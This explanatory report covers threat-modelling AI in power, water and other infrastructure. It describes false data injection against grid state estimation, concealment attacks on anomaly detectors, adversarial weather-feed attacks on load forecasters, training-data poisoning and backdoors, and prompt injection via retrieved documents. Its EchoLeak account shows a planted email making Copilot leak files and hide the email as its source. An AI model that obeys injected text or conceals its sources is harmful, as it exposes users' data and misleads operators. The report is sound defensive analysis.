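# Threat-modelling AI systems in critical infrastructure, and how wider AI adoption changes the threats

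## What does a threat model of AI in critical infrastructure cover?

Critical infrastructure consists of systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, the economy or essential services. It includes power grids, water utilities, hospitals and transport networks. Its operators have long used automatic control, statistical models and machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data. They are now adding large language models, which produce text in reply to a written request.

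A threat model is a structured account of what an operator wants to protect, who might attack it and how, what the consequences would be, and what the operator does about the threat. When an infrastructure system uses AI, the threat model has to cover much more than the AI model itself. Attackers can corrupt the AI model's training data or the documents it processes. They can also use their own AI to attack equipment that contains no AI. Even without an attack, the AI model can be wrong when people are relying on it.

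### Operational technology and its priorities

Infrastructure operators run two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) is the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. A water utility's customer database is IT, while the equipment that opens a valve or doses chlorine is OT.

Programmable logic controllers (PLCs) do much of the direct control of equipment in OT. A PLC is a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers. It runs the same short program repeatedly. For example, it might read a tank's level, compare it with the target, and start or stop a pump. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems gather readings from controllers at many sites and let staff send commands back. A distributed control system does a similar job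 within a single plant. Staff monitor and control the process through screens called human-machine interfaces, and a database called a historian stores the readings, often for years.

Physical safety and continuous operation come first in operational technology (OT), because a wrong command can release a chemical or send traffic into a collision. Office security teams, by contrast, often worry most about stolen data. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies, therefore uses "safety" only for physical safety and "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The two can conflict. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords is sensible in an accounts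 department but dangerous in a control room during an emergency.

Continuity matters almost as much. A hospital cannot close for an afternoon to install an update, and an abrupt stop can damage a generator or leave a district without water. Operators therefore change things slowly and keep equipment for decades. They also rely on safety interlocks, separate mechanisms that stop a process from entering a dangerous state whatever commands the control system sends. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's science agency CSIRO, argues that much AI-security research fits these conditions badly. That research often assumes that a defender can inspect the model and evaluate it offline in a controlled setting. Infrastructure operators have vendor products they cannot inspect, old equipment, and very little time to intervene. A defence that requires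 taking the model out of service for retraining may be unavailable when the operator needs it.

### Where AI sits in an industrial network

Engineers commonly describe an industrial network with the Purdue model, which divides the network into layers from field devices (level 0) to business systems (levels 4 and 5). CISA and its partners gave example AI uses for each layer.

| Purdue level | What sits there | Example AI uses |
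|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Readings supply training data and help to reveal unusual behaviour |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and similar units at remote sites | Small predictive models on some modern controllers detect local anomalies, balance loads or help to hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Predictive models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff |
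| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians, production management systems | Predictive models estimate when equipment will need maintenance; other models offer recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents streamline office and engineering work; other models analyse OT and IT data together to detect threats |

Predictive models, which classify or forecast from measurements, mostly belong at levels 0 to 3. Language models and agents (AI systems that choose and carry out actions through software tools) mostly belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the OT network. The agencies' list shows where AI could be used, but it mixes established uses with potential ones, so it doesn't measure how much AI operators have installed.

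A model's level gives a first idea of what its mistakes can do. A wrong output from a model on a level 1 controller can reach a machine almost at once, whereas a person normally reads what a language model writes in the head office before it has any effect. But an assistant on the business network that reads maintenance records and drafts work orders can also affect equipment, by changing what a technician does to a pump. CISA also reports that some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection to function. Such a connection can bypass the layers between the plant floor and the internet. A threat model should mark the system's trust boundaries, including the new ones that adding AI tends to create. These are the points where data or commands pass between parts of the system that are trusted to different degrees.

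The agencies warn most bluntly about language models. They say these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, because the models can fabricate plausible but false answers.

### Four questions and six prompts

Threat modelling developed in software engineering, and many practitioners organise it around four questions that the security engineer Adam Shostack popularised: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What will we do about it? Did we do well enough?

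The four questions can be applied to a fictional case in CISA's guidance, in which an operator considers a model that should detect generator failures 30 days in advance. To answer "what are we working on?", the operator would diagram the sensors, the historian, the model, any link to the vendor, and the staff who schedule repairs. Under "what can go wrong?", the agencies' example lists only the risk that the operator replaces equipment too early. A threat model would also cover the opposite error, in which the model reports a failing generator as healthy, and whether somebody could cause that error on purpose. To answer "what will we do about it?", the operator would decide whether to remove, reduce, transfer or accept each threat. The example's success metrics are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. Those are reasonable business targets,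 but an operator could meet all of them and still have missed the most important threat, so "did we do well enough?" needs separate tests.

"What can go wrong?" is a very open question, and people answer it better with prompts. The best-known set is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six kinds of violation:

- Spoofing means posing as someone or something else. A device on a water network that poses as a pressure sensor can feed invented readings to a leak-detection model.
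- Tampering means altering data or software. Someone edits the stored vibration readings from which a maintenance model learns, and a worn bearing starts to look normal.
- Repudiation means denying an action when no record can settle the dispute. After a bad switching order on a power grid, the operator blames the AI assistant, the vendor denies it, and nobody kept a log.
- Information disclosure means exposing what should stay private. An engineer pastes a substation's network diagrams into a public chatbot to get help with a fault.
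- Denial of service means making a system unavailable. An attacker sends a hospital's scheduling model requests that demand so much computation that its answers come too late to use.
- Elevation of privilege means gaining powers one should not have. A rail contractor who may only file maintenance tickets words one so that an AI agent treats it as an order, and the agent acts with its own, wider permissions.

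STRIDE was built for software, and it leaves two gaps when applied to critical infrastructure. None of its six categories covers physical harm, so the analyst has to trace each threat to its effect on the pump, the breaker or the patient. All six also involve someone misbehaving. CISA's risk table includes deliberate manipulation, but it also lists poor training data, false alarms that distract operators, and drift, which is the loss of accuracy when live data stops resembling the data a model learned from.

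### Target, tool and dependency

AI can have three roles in a threat model. It may be the target, when an attacker manipulates an operator's model. It may be the attacker's tool, when a model helps someone write a deceptive message or find a weakness. Or it may be a dependency that fails, when the operator relies on a model that is wrong or unavailable. An attacker may cause such a failure, but it can also happen without one.

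Suppose a water utility uses an AI model to forecast demand and set the overnight pumping schedule, and one morning the town's reservoir runs low. An intruder may have altered the flow readings used in the forecast. In that case the AI was the target, and the remedy is to protect the readings and check them against other instruments. Alternatively, a criminal may have used a language model to write a convincing email, obtained an engineer's password and changed the schedule by hand. The forecasting model would have worked correctly, so hardening it would not help. There may also have been no attacker. If a new factory opened nearby, demand could have moved away from the pattern in the training data and made the forecast less accurate, and looking for intruders would waste time. A newspaper could fairly call any of these an AI incident, but a count that combined them would not help the utility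 decide where to spend its money.

The main reference works differ in what they cover. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), leaves out failures that happen without an adversary. It also leaves conventional break-ins at the platform that hosts a model to older cybersecurity taxonomies. An operator who worked only from this taxonomy would cover one of the three roles thoroughly and miss most of the other two.

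A single incident can combine these roles. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a grid operator uses a vendor's AI assistant for incident triage and maintenance planning. The assistant looks up information in manuals, incident tickets and notes on the grid's layout. An adversary corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a tired operator accepts it because it looks like normal procedure. The assistant was the target, and the operator's dependence on it let a false document cause a physical event. If the adversary had used a language model to write the document, AI would also have been the tool.

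The survey uses this case to criticise the usual ways of sorting threats. It argues that labels such as "prompt injection" or "attack on AI" record how the trouble began, but not why it spreads to neighbouring systems or why people fail to stop it. It proposes tracing five mechanisms instead: new attacker and defender capabilities, routes of infiltration, spread between systems, loss of control, and the organisation's capacity to respond. The criticism is fair for anyone studying a whole sector. But an operator first needs to know where a failure started and whose job it is to fix it, and the three roles cover that narrower question.

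### The parts that can be attacked

A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can feed something into it, change it or take something out. An AI system's attack surface has at least seven parts, most of them outside the model.

The earliest target is the training data. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts this data so that the model later behaves wrongly, and may never need to touch the finished model. Infrastructure operators gather sensor readings from scattered sites in one place for training, and CISA warns that such a collection also helps an attacker plan a more precise attack on the physical process.

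Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Someone who can alter them, for instance at a supplier, can plant a hidden behaviour that a trigger later activates, and someone who can copy them can study the model for as long as they like. Attackers can sometimes copy a model without breaking in. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security training site CyberDefenders, describes a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team, staff who play the attacker, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model enough to build a working imitation, searched the imitation for inputs it mishandled, and used those inputs to make the real model approve requests it should have refused. Vassilev and colleagues note that such extraction is often a step towards another attack, because knowing a model's structure makes stronger attacks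 possible.

Live inputs are the data a model receives while in use. Changing them so that the model gives a wrong output is called evasion. The familiar laboratory cases involve cameras. In one, a vision system reads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign. For a model at Purdue levels 1 to 3, the inputs are readings of pressure, flow, voltage or vibration.

Many language-model systems also retrieve documents and place them in the model's input before it answers. This allows prompt injection, in which the model follows text placed in its input as if its user had written it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the problem arises because data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. For example, a maintenance manual and an instruction to ignore the manual both reach the model as text.

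The damage a model can do depends on the tools connected to it. A model that only answers questions can mislead its reader, but one that can send messages, change records or issue commands can also act on instructions an attacker has planted in its input.

Hosting covers the servers, cloud accounts and update channels the system runs on. Attacks on these are usually ordinary ones that use stolen passwords or exploit unpatched software. They deserve attention because a team focused on AI-specific threats may overlook them.

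The last part of the threat model is the people who act on the AI system's outputs. According to CISA, false alarms add to operators' mental load and can lead them into further errors. An attacker who can provoke repeated false alarms may therefore gain something even if the model never misses a real fault.

### How NIST and MITRE organise the attacks

Two public catalogues describe attacks on these parts, and they sort them on different principles.

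Vassilev and colleagues divide AI systems into predictive AI, which they say still dominates industrial use, and generative AI, which includes language models. Within each kind, they classify attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, and by what the attacker knows and can control. For predictive systems, the goals are the three classic ones of computer security. Attacks on availability keep others from using the system, attacks on integrity make it produce wrong results, and attacks on privacy extract information about the model or its data. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse, in which the attacker gets around a model's restrictions and uses it as a tool to do harm.

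The knowledge dimension ranges from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, to black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and may only be able to send queries. Researchers study the white-box case mainly to test a system against the worst possible adversary. An attack's success under white-box conditions is therefore weak evidence that an outsider could carry it out against a particular utility.

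Under this scheme, the tampered vibration readings from the STRIDE list are an attack on a predictive system at the training stage. The goal is to break integrity, and the attacker needs control over part of the training data. A defender can work back from the required access to see which attacks are possible. If outsiders can't write to the historian, they can't carry out this attack that way, though an insider may still be able to. A backdoor in a predictive model, which lies dormant until a particular pattern appears in the input, normally requires control of the live inputs as well as the training data.

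The taxonomy also notes that widely used machine-learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that support much of modern cryptography. Developers therefore adopt most protections because they appear to work in tests, and new attacks may defeat them. Vassilev and colleagues intend to revise the document as the field develops, but NIST's publication page still gives the March 2025 edition, with a corrected file from April and a June note about an error in the index of attacks.

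The other catalogue is ATLAS, from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE (2023) modelled it on ATT&CK, its older and widely used catalogue of how intruders behave in computer networks. Both are matrices in which each column is a tactic, meaning what the attacker wants to achieve at that stage, and lists the techniques for achieving it. CyberDefenders count 16 tactics in the May 2026 release, of which 14 come from ATT&CK. The two new tactics are gaining access to a model, which can mean anything from sending it queries to holding its weights, and staging an attack on it, for example by building an imitation to practise on. The overlap shows that much of an attack on an AI system is ordinary intrusion, which defenders already have ways to look for.

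For example, the ATLAS definition of prompt injection, which MITRE D3FEND's *LLM Prompt Injection* reproduces, describes inputs that make a language model act in unintended ways and can give an attacker a first foothold for further steps. NIST's scheme would classify this attack by the attacker's goal, whereas ATLAS places it in a sequence, which helps a defender ask what came before it and what would come next.

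ATLAS changes quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in the September 2025 release, and by May 2026 there were about 101 and 57. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that MITRE now publishes monthly releases and has expanded its coverage of language models and agents, so the May figures are probably already out of date. The growth shows that people are documenting more attacks, but it is weaker evidence that more attacks are happening. The case studies are also not all crimes. MITRE says that the catalogue draws on red-team demonstrations as well as observed attacks, and the case studies include the Microsoft exercise, although CyberDefenders call them real attacks on real systems. ATLAS now grades the evidence for each technique, which helps to separate demonstrations from observed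 attacks.

The list of contributors suggests another limit, as it includes no electricity or water utility. Cunningham and Dotter thank sixteen organisations for the latest phase of work, among them banks, security firms, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and the industrial manufacturer Siemens. An analyst has to turn back to ATT&CK, which has a separate section on industrial control systems, for the steps that take place in the plant itself. MITRE added finer-grained techniques to that section in April 2026 (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). An analyst would need entries from both catalogues to describe an attack that begins with a poisoned document and ends at a circuit breaker.

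## How can models that read sensor data be misled?

Predictive models in power grids and water plants do three main jobs. Load forecasters estimate how much electricity people will use over the coming hours or days. Anomaly detectors compare live readings with a learned pattern of normal operation and raise an alarm when the two diverge. Maintenance predictors estimate when a machine is likely to fail. All three rely on data from sensors or outside services, so an attacker who can change that data can mislead a model without tampering with its software.

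*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) describes evasion as adding a change Δx to the input x of a trained model f, so that the model outputs f(x + Δx) instead of f(x). The attacker keeps Δx below some limit because anyone monitoring the data would notice a large change. Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker alters the training data.

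### False data in power-grid state estimation

The basic weakness is older than the use of neural networks in control rooms. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, found it in state estimation, the calculation a control centre uses to work out what its grid is doing. Meters at substations report power flows with small errors. Software finds the grid state that best fits all the reports, and staff use that estimate to judge what would happen if, say, a generator broke down.

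Engineers often simplify the physics to a linear equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, x is the list of unknowns that describe the grid's state (mostly voltage angles), and e is the list of measurement errors. H is a table of numbers, built from the network's layout and the electrical properties of its lines, that gives the readings any state would produce. A grid has more meters than unknowns, so each reading can be partly checked against the others. The software chooses the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

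To catch faulty meters, the software then calculates the residual, ‖z − Hx̂‖, which is the overall distance between the actual readings and those the estimated state would produce. If the residual exceeds a threshold, at least one reading is probably bad. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept.

But the residual only measures whether the readings agree with each other and with the network model. It can't reveal whether they are true. Suppose an attacker adds a false signal a to the readings, and chooses a = Hc for some list of numbers c. That is exactly how the readings would have changed if the state of the grid had really moved by c. The software therefore estimates x̂ + c, and the difference between readings and estimate becomes

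(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The terms in c cancel. The estimate is wrong by c, and the residual is the same as before the attack.

For example, suppose two meters measure the same quantity and both read 100. The best estimate is their average, 100, and the residual is zero. If an attacker raises both readings by 10, the estimate rises to 110 and the residual is still zero. If the attacker raises only one of them by 10, the estimate rises to 105, each reading differs from it by 5, and the residual is √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. In general, raising both readings by any amount c leaves the residual unchanged, while raising one of two agreeing readings by c gives a residual of c/√2.

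With a third meter that the attacker can't reach, the readings are 110, 110 and 100, the estimate is about 106.7, and the residual is about 8.2. The attacker could remove the disagreement only by raising the third reading too. The third meter also has to be independent of the other two, because if all three send their readings through the same compromised device, the attacker can change them all at once.

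The third meter shows that the readings conflict, but not which ones are false. The oldest clean-up methods discard the reading furthest from the estimate, which in this example is the only true one. Power engineers knew that several related errors could make a good meter look bad, and they had developed methods for such cases. But Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out, in the full version of their study, that those methods start from the same residual test, so an attack that leaves the residual unchanged never triggers them. To benefit from a protected meter, an operator has to trust it more than the others in advance.

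The same logic holds in a full-sized network. In simulations of a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, compromising 10 meters was usually enough to put a chosen error into one chosen quantity. Each quantity directly affects only the meters around it, so only those meters' readings have to be consistent with the error.

However, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the current H, which normally only the control centre holds and which changes whenever a line fails or goes out for maintenance. The attacker must also alter readings from meters that often stand inside guarded substations. The linear equation is an approximation that becomes less accurate in large grids, and an experienced operator might notice that the estimated state of the grid looks odd. The derivation proves that the residual test can miss some false readings, but it shows much less about how easily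 an outsider could exploit this.

### Learned anomaly detectors

A learned anomaly detector learns from past data how the plant's readings normally move together, without anyone writing down an H, and raises an alarm when new readings break the pattern. It still tests for consistency, so it has the same kind of blind spot. Instead of solving an equation, the attacker has to find false readings that fit the learned pattern.

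Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested this on water distribution systems. Their main target was an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce the readings it is given. Because it was trained only on data from normal operation, it reproduces normal readings more accurately than abnormal ones. The size of its error serves as the residual, and the alarm threshold was higher than 99.5% of the training errors.

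The team used two datasets containing attacks on pumps and valves to test whether false readings could hide those attacks. One dataset came from a simulated water network with 43 readings every 15 minutes, and the other from a physical testbed in Singapore with 82 sensors that reported every second. The team measured recall, which here is the share of time steps during an attack that the detector flagged.

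All the attackers in the study could intercept readings on their way from the controllers to the SCADA system. The best-informed attacker knew the detector's internals and thresholds and could test false readings against it. A second attacker, who knew only the general type of detector, recorded normal traffic and trained a separate neural network to make abnormal readings look normal. In the crudest method, replay, the attacker sent old readings from the same hour of an earlier day.

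| Sensors under the attacker's control | Method and knowledge | Recall, simulated network | Recall, testbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| All | Full knowledge of the detector | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | General type of detector only | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Those of one controller | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Those of one controller | Full knowledge of the detector | 0.34 | 0.12 |
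| Those of one controller | General type of detector only | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controlled every sensor did not need machine learning. Replaying earlier readings hid the attack at least as well as any other method, because those readings are consistent with each other. Replay became unreliable when the attacker controlled only some of the sensors. In one series on the simulated network, replaying a chosen subset of readings made the detector flag more of the attack than no concealment did, until the subset reached 40 of the 43 readings. The replayed readings did not match those from the untouched sensors, just as the third meter's readings did not match those from the other two.

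The learned methods matter for an attacker who can change only some of the sensors. On the testbed, an attacker with full knowledge of the detector cut its recall to 0.12 by changing 4 of the 82 sensors. An attacker who did not know the detector, and could see and change only one controller's sensors, still cut recall to 0.39 on the simulated network and 0.45 on the testbed.

Recall here counts moments rather than attacks, so a recall of 0.14 does not mean that 86% of attacks went unnoticed. One alarm during a two-day attack may be enough to send somebody to look. The result from running the detector live on the testbed is harder to discount. The detector caught four of five manipulations of the equipment without concealment and none with it. The attacker in that test controlled all the sensor readings, and the researchers simulated the step of altering them.

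In a newer experiment, *Baiting AI*, Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues (2026) attacked the timing of messages instead of their content. They built a testbed that mixes liquids from two tanks in a third, with the kind of industrial controller that real plants use. They then trained two cooperating AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and reward. The agents earned reward for disturbing the process, which wears out valves and spoils the mixture, and lost it for behaviour that a detector would notice. AI was both the attacker's tool and the target, because five neural-network detectors monitored the traffic.

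The five detectors had recall between 0.84 and 0.99 against a crude attack that delayed messages at random. Recall fell to about 0.70 against the trained agents, even though the attacker knew nothing about the detectors' design. About half of the alarms were also false, compared with at most 18% under the crude attack. Staff who find nothing behind every second alarm may stop checking. Recall for the slower, more cautious version of the attack dropped to between 0.28 and 0.37 when the attacker knew part of the detectors' design, and to practically zero when the attacker knew all of it.

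The attacker in this study needed access to the lowest part of the plant's network, between the controller and its valves and level meters. The damage was also gradual. In the team's tuning runs, the chosen settings increased the number of operating cycles by about 8% and cut throughput by about 4%. Pasikhani and colleagues expect the method to work best in batch processes such as blending and dosing, where small delays are hard to tell from ordinary variation, and less well in motion control or safety loops, where a delay of milliseconds may be noticeable. They tested only neural-network detectors, not ones that check readings against fixed physical rules, such as the balance of liquid flowing in and out of a tank.

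These results depend heavily on what the attacker knows, and much of the literature assumes a well-informed attacker. *HKD-ACPA* (2026), a study of learned detectors in power grids, notes that most existing methods assume either full access to the model or the ability to query it repeatedly. It instead assumes an attacker who has only local measurements and a record of the detector's past outputs.

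### Forecasts that depend on outside data

An attacker may be able to mislead a load-forecasting model without access to the plant. These models predict demand from past demand, the calendar and weather forecasts, and utilities commonly get the weather forecasts from an outside service over the internet. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Tan and Zhang, 2019) studies an attacker who changes only the temperatures in those forecasts.

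The researchers trained three neural-network forecasters on demand in Switzerland, then let an attacker alter each temperature input by at most 4°F (about 2°C). The attacker knew the general family of the model but none of its parameters. In one version of the attack, the attacker used historical data to train an imitation forecaster to practise on. In the other, the attacker could send the real forecaster a limited number of queries and see how its forecasts changed. The forecasters' average error rose from 1.5–1.7% to 9–13%.

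If the forecast is too high, the operator wastes money starting unneeded generators, but if it is too low, too few generators may be running to meet demand. The team simulated forecasts that were too low over ten weeks, using a simplified system of seven generators. On 27% to 31% of days, the system had to shed load, meaning that it cut off some customers to keep supply and demand in balance.

Those percentages probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulated operator planned only once, a day ahead, and held a reserve of just 3% of forecast demand. It cut customers off whenever the scheduled generators fell short, whereas a real operator could revise the forecast during the day, start other generators or import power. The imitation forecaster also learned from the same data as the real one, and Chen and colleagues say that a smaller or different dataset could weaken the attack.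 The evidence for the rise in forecasting error is stronger. As in the toy case, the defence is an independent measurement, which could come from a second weather service or a thermometer on the utility's own roof.

Operators have less margin for error after a blackout, when they reconnect a district piece by piece and rely at each step on a forecast of how much power the returning customers will draw. In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) modelled an attack on these forecasts, using a modified version of a standard local network with 123 nodes. Their method changes only the few weather values that most influence the forecast. In the harder version, the attacker can query the forecasting model but knows nothing about its internals. The changes made some stages of the restoration plan impossible to carry out, because the available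 generators could not match the real demand or could not change their output fast enough. The researchers propose the method as a stress test that utilities can use to find the inputs their recovery plans depend on most.

Kortmann and Cramer found less cause for concern in industrial demand response, in which a factory shifts production to the hours when electricity is cheap. They trained a price forecaster on German market data and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. One of their attacks pushed each day's forecast towards the opposite pattern, so that expensive hours looked cheap and cheap hours looked expensive. When the changes were small enough to be hard to notice, flexible production still kept about 90% of its financial advantage over running at a constant rate.

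The results of these studies differ largely because the forecasts are used for different things. A factory that misjudges prices still makes its product within safe limits and pays somewhat more for power. A grid has to match supply and demand at every moment, and a network that is restarting has few generators with which to do so. Kortmann and Cramer also found that the direction of a change mattered as well as its size, since an error costs money only if it leads the factory to a worse schedule. An operator who wants to know how exposed a forecaster is should therefore check how errors affect the decisions based on the forecast, not just how much the forecasting error increases.

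### Poisoning the data a model learns from

An evasion attack usually lasts only while the attacker keeps changing the inputs, but a poisoned model keeps giving wrong outputs after the attacker has left, until somebody retrains it on clean data.

Load forecasters are again the clearest example. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ₀ Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) describes attacks that raise or lower a random share of the historical demand figures by some percentage before training. A forecaster trained on inflated figures tends to overestimate demand, which can be expensive. The study's forecaster is an ordinary linear regression rather than a neural network, and any method fitted to past data has the same weakness.

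A crude poisoning attack pushes all of a model's forecasts in one direction, and anyone who compares the forecasts with actual demand will notice. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until the backdoor's trigger appears. *Mind the Intention* (2026) examines backdoors in the forecasting models that guide the operation of local distribution networks, and calls for more work on defences.

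Anomaly detectors can also be misled through their training data. The detector that Erba and colleagues attacked uses this data both to learn what normal operation looks like and to set its alarm threshold. If an attacker is already manipulating the process while the operator collects the data, the detector can learn to reproduce the manipulation as normal. The detector's larger errors on this data also raise the threshold, so other anomalies may pass too. Designers often assume that the training data is clean. *Adapting Noise-Driven PUF and AI for Secure WBG ICS* (Kelly and Chamon, 2025), for example, states that its design needs a trusted setting for the first calibration and untampered training data. An operator who installs such a detector in a plant that has been running for years has to establish for itself that these conditions hold.

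By the same reasoning, maintenance predictors are open to both kinds of attack. An attacker could smooth the live vibration signal of a failing pump, or tamper with the stored readings, as in the earlier example of the worn bearing. This is inferred from the experiments described here, which tested detectors and forecasters, not maintenance predictors. Slow wear should help the defender, because the attacker has to keep up the deception for weeks or months, and a technician with a hand-held vibration meter can expose it in minutes.

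### Why an attacker would bother to hide

Someone who can change a plant's sensor readings can often do more damage by simpler means. The attackers in the water experiments had access to the control network, and researchers usually assume that such an intruder can also send commands to pumps and valves. If they are right, an attacker who can already damage the plant has little need to fool the anomaly detector. The replay results partly support this argument, because the attacker with the most access gained nothing from the most sophisticated methods.

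Hiding an attack gives it time to work. An operator who sees a tank overflowing will stop the pump within minutes, but damage from wear or a slightly wrong mixture needs days or weeks to build up without interference. As Erba and colleagues recount, Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, changed the speed of the centrifuges while falsifying the readings so that the process appeared normal. Stuxnet did not have to fool a learned detector, but it shows that a real attacker thought concealment was worth a great deal of effort.

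The reply is convincing for attackers who want slow or repeated damage and who control only part of a plant, but it is weak for someone who wants a sudden blackout and doesn't mind being discovered. The objection hardly applies to forecasting, because a person who tampers with a weather feed may have no access to the grid's controls, and the false forecast may be the only way to influence those controls.

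### Telling an attack from drift

Most wrong outputs from a predictive model occur without an attacker. Many come from drift, as pumps age or customers install solar panels. Even a detector that is working properly raises false alarms. The detector on the Singapore testbed raised two, each lasting ten minutes, during seven hours of normal operation.

A model's error rate can look the same under drift as under attack. In drift, the readings are accurate but the model is out of date, whereas an evasion attack feeds false readings to a model that may still work as well as before. A broken sensor also produces false readings. The first useful check is therefore to compare the suspect sensor with a hand-held gauge or a separately wired instrument. If they agree, drift is the more likely explanation, although poisoned training data would produce the same result. If they disagree, somebody has to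 find out whether the sensor has failed or the reading changed on its way to the control room.

The pattern of errors gives weaker clues. A sudden change that coincides with an unexplained login is suspicious, and so are errors that always fall in the most harmful direction. But a new factory can also suddenly make every forecast too low, and the agents in *Baiting AI* were rewarded for staying inconspicuous. Kelly and Chamon describe separating natural noise from faulty or malicious measurements as an open research problem. Their detector reached 95% accuracy, but only in simulation.

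Operators usually correct for drift by retraining the model on recent data from the plant, but this can make an attack worse. If the recent data contains a slow manipulation, the retrained model will treat the manipulation as normal, and an evasion attack becomes a poisoning attack. Checking a sample of the new data against independent instruments before each retraining reduces that risk. Running the old model alongside the new one for a while also helps, because a reading that only the old model flags is worth checking on site.

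## How can language-model assistants and agents be turned against their operators?

An attacker may be able to mislead a language model with a few ordinary sentences, perhaps sent by email, whereas misleading a load forecaster requires false numbers that look plausible. Infrastructure operators use language models as assistants, which answer questions or draft documents for staff, and as agents, which can also take actions such as filing a work order or buying a part.

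### Why a language model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

The software around a language model joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents into one text. The model uses all of this text to work out what should come next, so any part of it can influence the answer. Developers can label a document as untrusted and train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the labels are part of the same text, and the training produces a tendency that the right wording may overcome.

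Databases had a similar problem. If a website pastes a customer's name into a database command, a customer can type a "name" that contains a command. The dependable fix is to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as a command. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that this kind of fix does not carry over to language models because natural language is too flexible for software to check a document against a fixed format.

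Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document would interfere with legitimate work. A technician who asks how to restart a pump, for example, wants the assistant to use the instructions in the maintenance manual. The model has to distinguish these from instructions that someone without authority has addressed to the model itself. A person would judge this partly by who sent the document and whether the request was normal, but the model has to rely mostly on the text, which the attacker wrote.

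### How an outsider's text reaches a pump

Suppose a water utility gives its technicians an assistant that searches equipment manuals, past repair tickets and supplier notices. The attacker is an outsider with no account on the assistant.

The attacker first has to get text into one of those sources. A contractor can write in a ticket's comment field, and anyone can send an email that resembles a supplier's notice. An employee might download a doctored manual from an unofficial website. The assistant's software then cuts each document into passages and indexes them by subject. The attacker's passage may sit in the index for months without any effect.

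When a technician asks why a pump is vibrating, the software retrieves the passages closest in subject to the question and adds them to the model's input. The attacker's passage must concern the right equipment to be retrieved, so knowing which pumps the utility uses helps the attacker. Unless the designers kept each passage's source details, the attacker's passage reaches the model without the sender's address, the date or other details that might look odd.

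The model may treat the passage as an instruction or as a fact. An instruction might tell the assistant to leave a certain warning out of its answers. A false fact might be the wrong maximum pressure for a valve, presented as a supplier's correction. A filter that looks for commands addressed to the model may catch the instruction, but it will miss the false fact, which is an ordinary sentence with a wrong number in it. Somebody has to check that number against the manufacturer's original document.

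Finally, the answer reaches a technician or a connected tool. The technician may notice that something is wrong, although people often trust such recommendations too readily. A tool will carry out any correctly formatted request that its permissions allow.

A forged notice could fool a technician who read it directly, but an assistant adds to the danger. It removes the clues that might have given the forgery away, blends the false passage with genuine ones, and can repeat the error to every technician who asks. Showing the source of each claim restores some of the missing context. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends this for agents. The software around the model should attach the references, because an injected instruction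 can direct the model to omit them.

This example is hypothetical, as is Thapa and colleagues' example of a grid operator's assistant recommending an unsafe switching action. The best-documented real flaw of this kind was in office software.

### EchoLeak and related flaws

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office programs, can search the emails and files its user has permission to open. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could extract some of that material by sending the user a single email. They called the flaw EchoLeak.

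The email contained instructions for Copilot, disguised as normal business content. Nothing happened until the user asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email to help answer it. According to Reddy and Gujral, the instructions then led Copilot to put sensitive details from the user's files or messages into its answer, in a form that made the program displaying the answer send them to the attacker's server. The user did not have to click on anything. The instructions also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the user could not see where the answer had come from.

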